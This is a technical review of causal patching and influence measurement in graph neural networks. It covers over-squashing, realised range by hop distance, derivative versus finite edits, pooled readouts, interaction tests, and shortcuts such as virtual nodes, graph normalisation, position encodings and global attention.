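A weak patching effect is poor evidence that the graph has a narrow passage between the edit and the target. The raw differences along the route are more informative because they show where the signal shrinks. Adding edges to fix the problem can widen a narrow passage, but each new edge also brings more messages that compete with the one under study.

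*Short-Range Oversquashing* (Mishayev, Amir and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes bottlenecks from vanishing gradients. Its test graph has $n$ source nodes and $n$ target nodes, all attached to one hub. Each source has an identifier and a label, and each target must output the label of the source with the matching identifier. Two layers are enough in principle. The paper compares this task with copying one label around a ring, which needs many layers but only a fixed width.

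On the ring, accuracy and gradient size both fell sharply with distance. With the hub, accuracy fell as $n$ grew, but the gradients shrank only slightly. This slight drop is consistent with the weight of 1/202 calculated above, because trained weights can make up for averaging. The gradient norm in the experiment also describes the model's output as a whole, so it may be a poor measure of one particular source's influence.

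Mishayev and colleagues also proved that the hub's states must contain at least

$$\frac{n}{2b}\log_2\frac{n}{2}$$

numbers in total, each stored in $b$ bits, because the hub has to distinguish every possible assignment of labels to sources. This minimum is surprisingly small. For 200 sources and 32-bit numbers it is 21, yet accuracy still fell in networks with 256 or 1,024 numbers per state. Storage capacity alone therefore can't explain the failures. Mishayev and colleagues suspect that the harder part is learning to combine a large set of inputs into one state without distorting them. An attention network with wide states did reach 90% accuracy at 200 sources, but it was difficult to train.

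When patching, a label can therefore reach the target strongly and still be unreadable. Swapping one source's label should change the output at the matching target and nowhere else. If the output changes by similar amounts at many targets, the signal has arrived but the network has mixed it with others. If no target's output changes measurably, the signal has more likely become too weak. Patching the hub's whole state cannot distinguish these cases, because the hub is the only candidate site at layer 1 and the effect there is always 1.

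Extra connections do not necessarily help. When Mishayev and colleagues added more hubs, each joined to every source and target, the graph became better connected but accuracy was lower than with one hub. The hubs all receive the same messages and end up with the same states, so the added hubs only duplicate the mixture that the first one carries.

In *Position*, Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026) question whether over-squashing matters much in practice. They tested three methods of rewiring, which change a graph's edges to improve the flow of information, on common benchmarks. None raised accuracy consistently, though some gains were sizeable. On the Photo dataset, the three methods reached 77.9%, 82.0% and 85.8%, compared with 86.0% for the best result without rewiring. On Proteins, the best rewired network scored 72.9%, compared with 66.5% for the best network without rewiring.

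Kormann and colleagues suggest that most of these tasks depend on information within a few hops. If so, a weak effect from a distant edit may be appropriate and need no repair. However, their evidence shows only that strengthening distant signals seldom improves accuracy, and rewiring also changes much else about the graph. It doesn't show that distant signals arrive intact, so a researcher who wants to know what a network computes still has to measure them.

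Kormann and colleagues share Bianchi's concern about averaging over all nodes at one distance. If one of thirty nodes at distance 5 changes the output by 0.3 and the others have no effect, the average is 0.01, which a reader could easily mistake for over-squashing. Reporting the largest effect at each distance next to the mean avoids this mistake.

Anyone who patches a rewired network should measure hop distance along the edges that carry its messages, which may differ from those in the original data. One of the three methods uses a different set of edges in every second layer, so the layer at which an edit reaches the target depends on which edges each layer uses. An edit that seems to arrive too early may have travelled along an edge that the rewiring added.

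## Trained models that ignore distances they can reach

A distant edit can also leave the target unchanged because the trained network does not use input from that far away. If nearby nodes are enough to lower the training error, or if no training example requires information from farther away, the network may never learn to pass useful information across the remaining hops. Bianchi trained networks with similar reach on tasks where the relevant distances were known, and found that the networks differed greatly in how they used distant input.

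### Influence by distance

Bianchi first reduces the output at node $v$ to a single score $s_v$. For a classifier, this is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. When features are continuous, the influence of node $u$ is the size of the gradient:

$$a_v(u)=\left\|\frac{\partial s_v}{\partial x_u}\right\|_2$$

When features are discrete, such as class labels, he replaces the features of $u$ with other values the task allows and averages the absolute change in the score. Dividing each node's influence by the total gives its share. The influence profile $p_v(r)$ is the combined share of all nodes at distance $r$, and the realised range $R_q$ is the smallest radius that contains at least a fraction $q$ of the total influence (90% for $R_{90}$).

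With four layers, the additive network on the nine-node path computes the target's final value as a weighted sum of the nodes' starting values. Each node's weight is its influence on the target.

| Distance from target | Nodes | Influence | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 19 | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| 1 | −1 and 1 | 16 + 16 | 42.7% | 68.0% |
| 2 | −2 and 2 | 9 + 10 | 25.3% | 93.3% |
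| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5.3% | 98.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.3% | 100% |

The network reaches four hops, but $R_{90}$ is only 2. An edit at distance 4 localises an effect best, yet that distance accounts for just 1.3% of the network's influence.

### Copying a label along a path

In Bianchi's Marked PathCopy, the copying task mentioned earlier, a network has to output the marked source's label at a node that carries a query marker. There are five possible labels, and three distractors on the path carry unrelated labels. Bianchi trained each network on 5,000 paths with the source and query 2 to 10 hops apart, then tested it on 500 new paths at each longer distance. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, where guessing would score 20%.

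| Network | Reach in hops | 11 hops | 12 hops | 15 hops | 20 hops | 21 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatedGCN | 20 | 54.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMP | 20 | 42.6 | 20.0 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| A-DGN | 20 | 92.7 | 37.7 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| MP-SSM | 20 | 96.7 | 58.6 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 20.8 |
| Stable-ChebNet | 20 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 95.4 | 20.0 |
| Tikhonov | whole graph | 100 | 100 | 97.7 | 30.1 | 24.4 |
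| GraphGPS | whole graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GRIT | whole graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Eight of the nine networks had at least 99.6% test accuracy at every trained distance, and the ninth, SONAR, never learned the task. GraphGPS and GRIT, which use attention between all pairs of nodes, stayed at 100% up to 40 hops, the longest distance tested. Stable-ChebNet failed only at distances where the hop-distance rule makes failure unavoidable. GatedGCN, AMP, A-DGN and MP-SSM failed at distances well within their reach, and GatedGCN and AMP were at chance accuracy two hops beyond the longest training distance.

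These failures to generalise do not prove that the four architectures are incapable of using 15 hops, because Bianchi never trained them at that distance. But when he repeated the test with the second-best training settings, GatedGCN, AMP and A-DGN again fell to chance by distance 15, so the failures are not specific to one choice of training settings.

A comparison of simpler filters helps rule out limited reach as the explanation. The Chebyshev and Monomial filters can represent the same polynomials of degree 20, and the two models have the same number of parameters. At distance 20, Chebyshev scored 99.7% and Monomial 19.3%. The models differ only in the basis used to express the polynomial, which affects how easily training finds a good one.

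In the same comparison, the accuracy of a filter that repeats one update 20 times peaked at even distances, for the parity reason given earlier. Bianchi chose which saved version of each filter to test using validation paths at distance 12, so only a test at every distance could reveal the pattern. Sampling only even distances would overestimate how reliably this filter uses distant input.

### Editing the source, the distractors and the query

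Because chance-level accuracy does not show what a network is responding to, Bianchi kept the trained weights and the graph fixed and edited the inputs in four ways: replacing the source's label, varying the distractors' labels, moving the source marker to a distractor, and moving the query marker to another node.

Replacing the source's label at distance 15 never changed the class predicted by GatedGCN or AMP. It changed A-DGN's prediction in 0.01% of cases and MP-SSM's in 2.5%. Varying the distractors' labels, however, changed MP-SSM's prediction in 51% of cases, so its output still depended on labels along the path, but mostly on the distractors' labels rather than the source's.

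Moving the query to within 2 to 10 hops of the source restored correct copying in all eight networks. The number of nodes and the edges stayed the same, so the longer paths did not themselves cause the failures.

These tests record only the predicted class, so GatedGCN's logits at distance 15 may still contain a small trace of the source's label.

Distractors also make a good control for patching. On a path, a researcher can put the source ten hops from the target on one side and a distractor ten hops away on the other, then swap each node's label in separate pairs of graphs. Both edits have the same arrival layer and slack. If the path extends far enough in both directions, their candidate sites are mirror images, and simple averaging would dilute both edits equally.

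A network that copies from the source should respond to the source edit and ignore the distractor edit. If it responds equally to both, it is using any label at that distance, regardless of the marker. For a fair comparison on a branching graph, the two nodes should be equally far from the target and have similar graph factors (the weight that averaging or normalisation alone gives them).

### Short ranges on tasks that need long ones

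In another of Bianchi's tasks, RangeProfileCopy, distant inputs contribute to the correct answer during training as well. Each node on a path or ladder graph receives random numbers, and the network must predict a weighted average of them at every node. In the hardest version, the weights decline slowly with distance.

Tikhonov, which solves a system of equations linking all the nodes, reproduced this average almost exactly, with an $R_{90}$ of about 19 hops. GatedGCN with 20 layers had an $R_{90}$ of 10 hops, MP-SSM 7.5 and AMP only 3.7. AMP can use any depth from 1 to 20 and learns how much weight to give each depth. It gave most of the weight to depths 3 to 7, so a researcher who chose edit distances based on AMP's nominal 20 layers would greatly overestimate its useful range.

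Repeated averaging, as well as training, can keep ranges short. Bianchi shows that this averaging spreads influence like a random walk, which usually ends about $\sqrt{T}$ hops from its start after $T$ steps. Doubling the range therefore takes roughly four times as many updates.

A long range does not guarantee accuracy either. GraphGPS had an $R_{90}$ of 48 hops, but its error was more than ten times that of Stable-ChebNet, which cannot use information from more than 20 hops away. Stopping Tikhonov's solver after 5 iterations instead of 30 raised its measured range from 18.8 to 38.8 hops and its error about 900-fold, so some measured influence can be numerical error.

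*Bilevel Graph Structure Learning, Revisited* (2026) also reports that, in a four-layer network that can reach eight hops, the derivatives between nodes six or more hops apart were numerically zero on all three flow datasets.

### Molecules that match up to a known radius

Real data can also contain pairs of inputs that differ only at a distance. For a test called RemotePairs, Bianchi searched for pairs of atoms in different molecules whose surroundings match in elements, bond types and rounded bond lengths within 2, 3 or 4 bonds, but differ further out. Networks trained to predict atomic charges then had to identify which atom in each pair has the larger charge.

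Each network received both complete molecules first, and then only the matching surroundings. The two cropped inputs are identical, so the predictions tie and the network scores 0.5. Any improvement over 0.5 with the complete molecules must come from atoms outside the matching region. The table gives the accuracy with complete molecules.

| Network | Match within 2 bonds | Match within 3 bonds | Match within 4 bonds |
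|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.648 |
| GatedGCN, 20 layers | 0.744 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| GatedGCN, 3 layers | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

GRIT averaged 69% over the three radii. The three-layer GatedGCN scored exactly 0.5 when the match extended to three or four bonds, as it had to, because its layers reach only three bonds. With a match of two bonds, its reach extends one bond past the match, but this barely helped. The 20-layer version did much better at two bonds, though its advantage shrank as the match grew. Its score of 0.539 at four bonds may be due to chance, because only 55 of the pairs that matched that far had a large enough charge difference to be scored.

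These pairs would suit patching, though Bianchi did not patch any states. Each atom in the matching region has a counterpart in the other molecule, so a researcher can copy states between them. If the match extends $r$ bonds, the target atom's state must be the same in both molecules up to layer $r$ and can first differ at layer $r+1$. This holds under degree normalisation too, because Bianchi also matched the number and type of bonds on the outermost atoms.

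The remaining $L-\ell$ layers after a patch at layer $\ell$ read only matched atoms if $L-\ell\le r$. Copying the states of all matched atoms must then reproduce the other molecule's prediction. For a 20-layer network and a four-bond match, this applies from layer 16 onwards. (GatedGCN's edge states need copying as well.)

Both inputs are real molecules, so the test avoids artificial feature values. But everything outside the matching region can differ at once. Patching could show when the outside information enters and which atoms carry it inwards, but not which distant atom it came from.

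### Other measures of range

Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, define range as the average distance from a node to its inputs, weighted by their influence. In the nine-node example, this average is 86/75, or about 1.15 hops. They prove that, for linear functions with one number per node, it is the only measure that ignores influences on other nodes, equals $r$ when all the influence comes from distance $r$, and combines separate influences in proportion to their strength.

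Bamberger and colleagues measured the range of trained models on standard benchmarks. On a task that classifies regions of images, message-passing networks had a range of 2 to 3 hops. Models with global attention reached about 10 hops and were more accurate. On two peptide tasks, message-passing networks stayed at about 1 hop, and longer-range models did no better. They measured the peptide networks before the pooling step. In networks like these, an edit five or six hops from the target node will probably have little effect, even if the network has enough layers to reach that far.

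In *Towards Quantifying Long-Range Interactions in Graph Machine Learning*, Liang, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026) report both the total influence at each distance and the average distance. They trained networks on the road maps of four cities, with labels that depend on junctions up to 16 hops away. A 16-layer graph convolutional network had an average range of 4.9 to 6.1 hops on the cities, compared with 2.6 on Cora and 1.3 on a larger citation graph.

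Ranges of 5 or 6 hops are not much more than $\sqrt{16}=4$, the spread expected from averaging alone. Yet all the networks became more accurate on the cities as depth rose from 2 to 16 layers, so distant input can improve predictions even when most of the influence comes from much nearer nodes. An average range therefore can't rule out an edit at distance 12, and it is worth checking the whole profile of influence by distance.

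Liang and colleagues sum the influence at each distance because an average can hide one important node. This is more of a problem at greater distances on a street grid, where the number of nodes at distance $h$ is proportional to $h$. But a sum can mislead someone who plans to edit a single node. In the five-layer binary tree from the previous section, the 32 leaves together have 4.2% of the influence on the root, but each leaf has only 0.13%. It is better to check the values for individual nodes before choosing which node to edit.

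PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.utils.influence* provides a function for this measure. The function extracts the target's neighbourhood up to a chosen number of hops and runs the model on that subgraph. For sum or mean aggregation, $L$ hops are enough, but symmetric normalisation needs $L+1$ because the extraction lowers the degrees of nodes at the subgraph's border, which changes the weights of their messages.

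### What derivatives miss

Both range measures rely on derivatives, which describe an infinitely small change at one input. As the shortest-path example showed, a derivative can be 0 where a finite edit has an effect. A derivative can also overestimate an edit's effect. Suppose the target's score is $\tanh(x)$ and the edited node's feature $x$ goes from 0 to 3. The derivative at 0 is 1, which predicts an increase of 3, but the actual increase is just under 1 because the function levels off.

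Work on patching in other kinds of network has found both errors. *Beyond Patching* notes that a gradient underestimates an intervention's effect when the output is locally flat at the clean input. *AtP* (2024) describes the same problem in attention, where a weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes, so gradients miss components that matter. To fix this, the paper recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps. Graph networks with attention could have the same problem.

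*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) found the opposite error: the gradient overestimated the effects of large interventions. A single correction factor, estimated from a few finite changes, removed most of the error, though the factor may depend on the size of the change. Because it multiplies the gradient, it also cannot recover the effect of a node whose derivative is zero.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to account for the curvature of the output. If the score is $x^2$ and $x$ goes from 1 to 3, the score rises by 8. The gradient predicts an increase of 4, and the second-order term supplies the other 4. The analysis assumes that the output is smooth along the whole change, which is false if a ReLU or maximum switches partway. If the score is $\max(0, x-1)$ and $x$ goes from 0 to 3, the first and second derivatives at the start are 0, but the score rises by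 2.

Derivatives are also harder to use when features and edges are discrete. For a class label, the derivative describes the effect of making a node belong very slightly more to another class, but a fractional label is not a valid input. Derivatives with respect to node features do not measure the effect of adding or deleting an edge.

Finite edits avoid these problems but take more computation, since each replacement needs its own forward run. Testing 80 nodes with four alternative labels each takes 320 runs, which is practical on small graphs. On larger graphs, researchers can use derivatives to shortlist nodes, provided they also test some nodes whose derivative is zero.

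### Choosing the distance

An edit at distance $L$ leaves the fewest candidate sites, but this is useful only if the trained network responds to the edit. Experimenters should therefore profile the network's response to edits at each distance before choosing one. The profile should use the same score as the patching experiment and, if possible, different graphs, because patching the same pairs that showed the largest effects in the profile would exaggerate how much the network relies on that distance.

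For the GatedGCN in the copying task, the farthest sensible distance is 10 hops, the longest in its training data, even though it has 20 layers. But on a long path, an edit at 10 hops leaves 171 candidate node sites in a 20-layer network, compared with 21 for an edit at 20 hops. Patching groups of sites and then splitting the groups that matter would keep the number of runs manageable.

An edit at 15 hops is still the right choice for studying why the network fails there. The raw differences along the path are then more informative than the normalised effect, because they can show whether the change fades before it reaches the query or reaches the query's state without changing the predicted class. Repeating the measurement with a distractor at the same distance would show whether the network treats the source any differently.

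## Global pooling and other graph-wide operations

Hop distance to a target is useful when the prediction is for one node. Many graph networks instead make a single prediction for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations. They combine the final states of all nodes by a sum, mean or maximum, a step called global pooling. The readout that contains this step may also include learned layers.

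The edited node's own final state goes into the pool, so an edit anywhere in the graph can affect the output, however few layers the network has. This is true even of an edit in a disconnected part of the graph. The usual control, an edit at distance $L+1$, therefore no longer works.

### Splitting the change by distance from the edit

Suppose the network sums the final states and then applies one linear layer. Its output is

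$$y=b+\sum_{v}\theta^{\top}h_v^{(L)}$$

where $\theta$ and $b$ are learned. Each node contributes its own term, so the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs is the sum of the differences in those terms. Grouping the nodes by their distance $k$ from the edited node $e$ gives

$$\Delta y=\sum_{k=0}^{L}\ \sum_{v:\,d(v,e)=k}\theta^{\top}\Delta h_v^{(L)}$$

The split is exact even when the message-passing layers are nonlinear. The outer sum stops at $L$ because a feature swap cannot spread more than $L$ hops.

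On the nine-node path with four additive layers, raising node 2 by one changes the final states by 1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4 and 1. With $\theta=1$, the pooled output rises by 81.

| Distance from the edit | Nodes | Change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 19 | 23% |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 16 + 16 | 40% |
| 2 | 0 and 4 | 10 + 10 | 25% |
| 3 | −1 and 5 | 4 + 4 | 10% |
| 4 | −2 and 6 | 1 + 1 | 2% |

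The edit's position still affects the size of the change. The same edit at node 6, the end of the path, raises the output by only 35, because fewer four-step routes start there.

With one target node, a patching site could carry the edit's effect only if it was close enough to both the edit and the target. Pooling removes the need to be close to the target, so all 25 sites that the edit at node 2 changes can carry its effect, compared with 11 when node 0 was the target. For example, node 2's state differs by 7 at layer 3 and passes that difference to three final states, so restoring it has an effect of 21/81, or 0.26.

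To narrow this down, a researcher can treat one node's term, $\theta^{\top}h_v^{(L)}$, as the output. That node is then the target, and the hop-distance rule applies again. The terms also provide a new control, because nodes more than $L$ hops from the edit must have identical final states in both runs. With the edit at node 6, those are nodes −2 to 1. The terms are worth checking even if the prediction stays the same, since an increase in the terms at one distance can cancel a decrease at another.

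For an edge flip, distance is measured from the nearer endpoint. In the earlier example of the chain t–a–b–c, deleting the edge between a and b lowered the final states from 13, 21, 21 and 13 to 8 each. The pooled output therefore falls by 36, with 26 coming from the endpoints a and b and 10 from their neighbors t and c. Restoring all of layer 2 fully recovered t's clean value, but it recovers only 20/36, or 0.56, of the drop in the pooled output. This is because the pooled output includes the endpoints, whose last update still runs without the edge. Only a full patch at the final layer is guaranteed to recover the clean output.

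### Mean, maximum and nonlinear readouts

Mean pooling divides the change by the number of nodes. The 81 becomes 9 on the nine-node path and would be 0.081 in a graph of 1,000 nodes. The shares and the normalised effects stay the same, but in a large graph the raw difference may be too small to distinguish from rounding error.

Maximum pooling, like maximum aggregation, passes on a change only if it affects the largest value in some entry of the state.

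With max pooling, the change in the output cannot be split into contributions from nodes at each distance. A researcher can instead record, for each entry of the pooled vector, which node supplied the maximum in each run and how far that node is from the edit. If the maximum changed, the state of at least one of these nodes must have changed, so at least one lies within $L$ hops of the edit when the edit is a feature swap.

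When a nonlinear function follows the pooling, the split by distance still holds for the pooled state, but not for the output. Suppose the output is the square of the pooled value, and an edit raises that value from 1 to 3, with distances 0 and 1 each contributing half of the increase. The output rises from 1 to 9. Restoring the final states at either distance lowers the pooled value to 2 and the output to 4, which removes 5/8 of the output's increase. The effects at the two distances therefore add up to 1.25 times the total effect.

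### Testing two edits together

In pooled networks, distance also limits which nodes can interact in a graph-level prediction. Two nodes interact if the effect of changing one depends on the other's features. *How does over-squashing affect the power of GNNs?* (Di Giovanni, Rusch and colleagues, 2023) measures this by the mixed second derivative of the output with respect to both nodes' features, and finds that this derivative is zero unless the network has at least $r/2$ layers, where $r$ is now the distance between the two nodes.

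The same limit holds for full-sized edits at nodes $u$ and $w$, if the readout is linear:

1. The final state of any node $i$ depends only on features within $L$ hops of $i$.
2. If $u$ and $w$ are both within $L$ hops of $i$, the route from $u$ to $w$ through $i$ has at most $2L$ steps, so $r\le 2L$.
3. If $r>2L$, every node's term responds to at most one of the edits. The change from making both edits is then the sum of the changes from making each alone.

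The test takes four runs: the clean graph, each edit alone, and both together. The interaction is

$$I=y_{uw}-y_u-y_w+y_{\text{clean}}$$

A positive value means the edits together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means they raise it by less.

For example, suppose every node on a path a–b–c–d starts at 0. At each layer, every node takes the maximum of its own value and its neighbours' values, and the readout sums the final values. Each edit raises one node's value to 1.

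| Edited nodes | Distance | Layers | First edit alone | Second edit alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| a and d | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| a and d | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −2 |

With one layer, a and c interact because b receives messages from both but can rise to 1 only once. Nodes a and d need a second layer before their signals can reach the same node.

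In the control, the two edits are $2L+1$ hops apart, where the interaction must be zero. Some graphs are too small for this. In a set of 12,000 small molecules, Di Giovanni and colleagues found that 11 layers were enough for any two atoms in the same molecule to interact, so an 11-layer network has no control pair in any of them.

The same counting gives a shorter limit for two edge flips. With sum or mean aggregation, they can interact only if their nearest endpoints are at most $2L-2$ hops apart. Symmetric degree normalisation raises the limit to $2L$.

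*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) proves the finite version for groups of any size. With linear pooling and a linear output layer, a group of nodes can contribute jointly only if the whole group lies within $L$ hops of a single node. Skipping the groups that cannot contribute makes exact calculations practical. For one molecule of 30 atoms, the method needed 7,693 runs of the model instead of about a billion.

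#### Locating the interaction

The interaction can first form at layer $r/2$, rounded up, at a node within that many hops of both edits. If the two edits are exactly $2L$ hops apart on a path, it can form only at the middle node, at the last layer. Calculating $I$ separately for each node's state at each layer shows where a trained network actually combines the two signals.

A zero interaction at a shorter distance is less informative. A purely additive network has no interaction at any distance, and a trained network may not combine those two inputs. The interaction may also be too weak to measure. Di Giovanni and colleagues estimate the interaction at minimum depth as roughly the product of the two nodes' influences on the meeting point. With the averaging weights calculated earlier for a path, two edits ten hops apart in a five-layer network each reach the middle with a weight of 1/243,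 so the product is about 1/59,000. The test also combines four outputs, each with its own rounding error.

Their experiments confirm that the minimum depth is often not enough. They placed two random numbers on atoms up to 14 hops apart and trained four networks to predict the tanh of their sum. Seven layers were enough for the signals to meet, but GatedGCN had its lowest error with 16 layers and the other three networks with 32, the most they tested.

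#### When distant edits interact anyway

Di Giovanni and colleagues assume a linear layer after pooling because they want to measure the interactions that message passing creates, and a nonlinear readout can also create interactions. If the output is the square of the pooled sum, which starts at 0, and two edits each add 1 to that sum, the output is 1 after either edit alone and 4 after both. The interaction is 2 at any distance, even without message-passing layers.

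Muschalik and colleagues observed this in trained networks. They compared two versions of a two-layer graph convolutional network that predicts mutagenicity, one with a linear readout and one with a small neural network as its readout. The two had similar accuracy, but the nonlinear readout produced interactions between atoms too far apart for message passing to combine.

Probabilities have the same problem, because they are a nonlinear function of the logits. Suppose two distant edits each raise a binary classifier's logit by 1, starting from 0. The logits add exactly, but the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.73 after one edit and 0.88 after both, an interaction of −0.08. The test should therefore use logits.

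Di Giovanni and colleagues' theorem covers maximum pooling, but only for second derivatives. These describe very small changes, during which the same node normally still supplies the maximum. Larger edits can change which node supplies it. Suppose two distant edits each raise a different node's final value from 0 to 1, and all other values are 0. The maximum is 1 after either edit alone and still 1 after both, so the interaction is −1.

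Applying the test before the nonlinear step avoids these false alarms. With sum or mean pooling, the pooled state must show no interaction between edits more than $2L$ hops apart. With maximum pooling, each node's final state must show no interaction unless the node is within $L$ hops of both edits. If an interaction appears outside these limits, either the code has a bug or some operation inside the layers is not local.

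### Finding shortcuts inside the layers

Several common components let an edit reach a target node without travelling hop by hop. The table gives the earliest layer at which the edit can arrive when a model combines one of them with ordinary sum or mean message passing. As before, $r$ is the target's distance from the edited node, and $q$ is its distance from the nearer endpoint of an edited edge. The table's values follow from the order in which each component reads and writes the states.

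| Component | Feature swap | Edge flip |
|---|---|---|
| None | $r$ | $q+1$ |
| Virtual node | $r$ or 2, whichever is smaller | $q+1$ or 3, whichever is smaller |
| Global attention | $r$ or 1, whichever is smaller | $q+1$ or 2, whichever is smaller |
| Normalisation over the graph's nodes | $r$ or 1, whichever is smaller | 1 |
| Laplacian encodings, recomputed | $r$ | 0 |
| Random-walk encodings of up to $K$ steps, recomputed | $r$ | $q-\lfloor K/2\rfloor$, or 0 if that is negative |

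A distant edge flip is a good diagnostic because its effect reaches the target at a different layer for each of the first four shortcuts in the table. If the target changes at layer 0, the input encodings are responsible. A first change at layer 1 suggests normalisation, at layer 2 global attention, and at layer 3 a virtual node. A feature swap cannot distinguish attention from normalisation, since both carry the change across the graph in one layer.

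#### Virtual nodes

*Understanding Virtual Nodes* (Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues, 2024) analyses the standard form, in which the virtual node reads every other node's previous state and they all read its previous state. A feature swap therefore changes the virtual node at layer 1 and can change every other node at layer 2. If the code updates the virtual node first and the other nodes read its new state in the same layer, the edit reaches them at layer 1.

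Southern and colleagues prove that, when the virtual node takes a mean, a node's sensitivity to another node's state two layers earlier is the same for all nodes more than two hops away. This makes the shortcut easy to recognise. Adding the same amount to the input state of a node 3, 10 or 20 hops from the target should have exactly the same effect on the target at layer 2. In a graph of 100 nodes, each edit shifts the mean by one hundredth of the amount added. The effects can differ in later layers, because each edit has also spread to the edited node's neighbours.

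To confirm the cause, a researcher can hold the virtual node at its clean values in every layer of the corrupted run. Only local routes then remain, so a target more than $L$ hops from the edit must return exactly to its clean state. Restoring the virtual node only at layer 1 may not be enough, because it receives information from the edited states again at layer 2.

#### Normalisation over the graph's nodes

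Some networks rescale node states by subtracting the mean over all nodes in the graph and dividing by the standard deviation. Both statistics are computed from the current graph, unlike in batch normalisation with stored averages, so a change at one node shifts the result at every node.

In the additive network on the nine-node path, the edit at node 2 raises nodes 1, 2 and 3 by one each at layer 1, so the mean over the nine nodes rises by 1/3. If the network then subtracts that mean, the target at node 0 falls by 1/3, one layer before message passing could carry the edit there. An edge flip also changes the target at layer 1, because it changes the values at its endpoints and therefore the mean.

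Freezing the mean and standard deviation at their clean values should remove every difference outside the local range. Normalising each node's state by its own entries, as layer normalisation usually does, creates no such differences.

Normalisation statistics may also cover several graphs, for example if batch normalisation is left in training mode. An edit to one graph can then change the predictions for others in the same batch. One can check for this by adding an unrelated graph to the batch and comparing its states with and without the edit. This is also a reason to keep the clean and corrupted graphs in separate batches, since each would otherwise alter the other's states.

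#### Position encodings

An edge flip can change position encodings, which are part of the input features, before the first layer. A feature swap does not change them.

Laplacian encodings come from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix with node degrees on the diagonal and −1 for each pair of connected nodes. Each eigenvector gives every node one coordinate, and changing a single edge can alter all of them. On the chain t–a–b–c, the first non-constant eigenvector gives the coordinates in the top row:

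| Graph | t | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.653 | 0.271 | −0.271 | −0.653 |
| Chain with an added edge between a and c | 0.816 | 0 | −0.408 | −0.408 |

Node t is one hop from the new edge, so message passing alone could not change it before layer 2, but recomputing the encodings changes it at layer 0.

Eigenvectors also have no fixed sign. The software may return −0.816 for t instead of 0.816, which would make a small edit look very large. Choosing the sign that agrees better with the clean vector solves this when the eigenvalues are distinct. Symmetric graphs such as rings have repeated eigenvalues, for which the software can also return different combinations of the eigenvectors. For feature swaps, computing the encodings once and using them in both runs is safest.

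Random-walk encodings usually record the probability that a random walk from a node is back at that node after 1, 2, and so on up to $K$ steps. A walk that returns within $K$ steps can go at most $K/2$ hops out, so an edge flip can change the encodings only of nodes within $K/2$ hops of an endpoint, which is ten hops when $K=20$. For example, deleting the edge between b and c in the chain leaves t's two-step return probability at 0.5 but raises its four-step probability from 0.375 to 0.5.

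Comparing the two runs at layer 0 reveals either kind of change. The researcher must then decide whether to recompute the encodings after the flip or freeze them at their clean values. Recomputing gives the network the input it would normally receive for the edited graph, so it is the right choice for measuring the flip's total effect. Freezing restores the $q+1$ rule and isolates the effect of message passing, but the encodings then don't match the graph's edges, a mismatch that probably never occurred in training.

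Running both versions, plus a third with the original edges and the new encodings, separates the effect of the edges from that of the encodings. Suppose the clean output is 4, and it falls to 3 when only the edges change, to 2.5 when only the encodings change, and to 0.5 when both change. Of the total fall of 3.5, the edges account for 1, the encodings for 1.5, and their interaction for the remaining 1. This is the two-edit test applied to the edge list and the encodings.

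#### Global attention

In a layer with global attention, each node's update uses the previous states of all the others. GraphGPS adds this to ordinary message passing in each layer. A feature swap can reach every node at layer 1. An edge flip takes one layer longer, because layer 1's attention uses input states that are the same with and without the flip. A flip would have no effect in a model with no message passing, encodings or other information about edges.

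Some designs weight attention by how close two nodes are in the graph. A flip that changes the target's distance to any node then changes the target's attention weights, so it can affect the target at layer 1.

If swapping the features of a node several hops away changes the target at layer 1, information is reaching the target sooner than hop distance allows. To measure how much of the effect travels through attention, a researcher can hold the attention output at its clean values for every node and layer. Any remaining effect must come through the local messages, which still obey the hop-distance rule.

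### Attention graphs in place of hop distance

If every node is one step from every other, hop distance cannot rank the possible edits. Attention weights offer an alternative. El and colleagues combine them into an attention graph, in which the entry for nodes $i$ and $k$ estimates how much information flows from $k$ to $i$ over the whole network. They average the attention matrices of the heads within each layer and multiply the results across layers:

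$$A_{\text{total}}=A_{\text{layer 2}}\,A_{\text{layer 1}}$$

For example, suppose the target t gives weight 0.6 to node j and 0.4 to itself in layer 2. In layer 1, j gives the edited node weight 0.5 and t gives it 0.1. The total weight from the edited node to t is $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.1=0.34$.

El and colleagues compared these graphs with the original edges on seven datasets. They kept only the strongest attention links, about as many as the input graph has edges, and used an F1 score to measure the overlap, with 100% meaning a perfect match. When attention was unrestricted, no model scored above 4%. Models with a built-in preference for nearby nodes scored between 28% and 86%.

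In the unrestricted models, the average attention to a non-neighbour was between 0.55 and 1.28 times the attention to a neighbour, and it varied little with hop distance. A node two hops away was therefore generally no better a place for an edit than one ten hops away. In the models with the preference for nearby nodes, the ratio was at most 0.03, so hop distance is still a reasonable first guide, though no longer a strict limit.

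The unrestricted models also developed what El and colleagues call reference nodes, which received high attention from all other nodes. They suggest that these models classify a node by comparing it with the reference nodes, but they did not test this by intervening. A patching experiment could test it. If the explanation is right, changing a reference node's features should affect predictions across the graph, and far more of them than the same change at an ordinary node.

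To choose edits for one target, a researcher can rank the other nodes by their entries in the target's row of the attention graph. To test whether attention or hop distance better predicts the edits' effects, the researcher can compare nodes at the same distance but with different attention, and nodes with similar attention at different distances.

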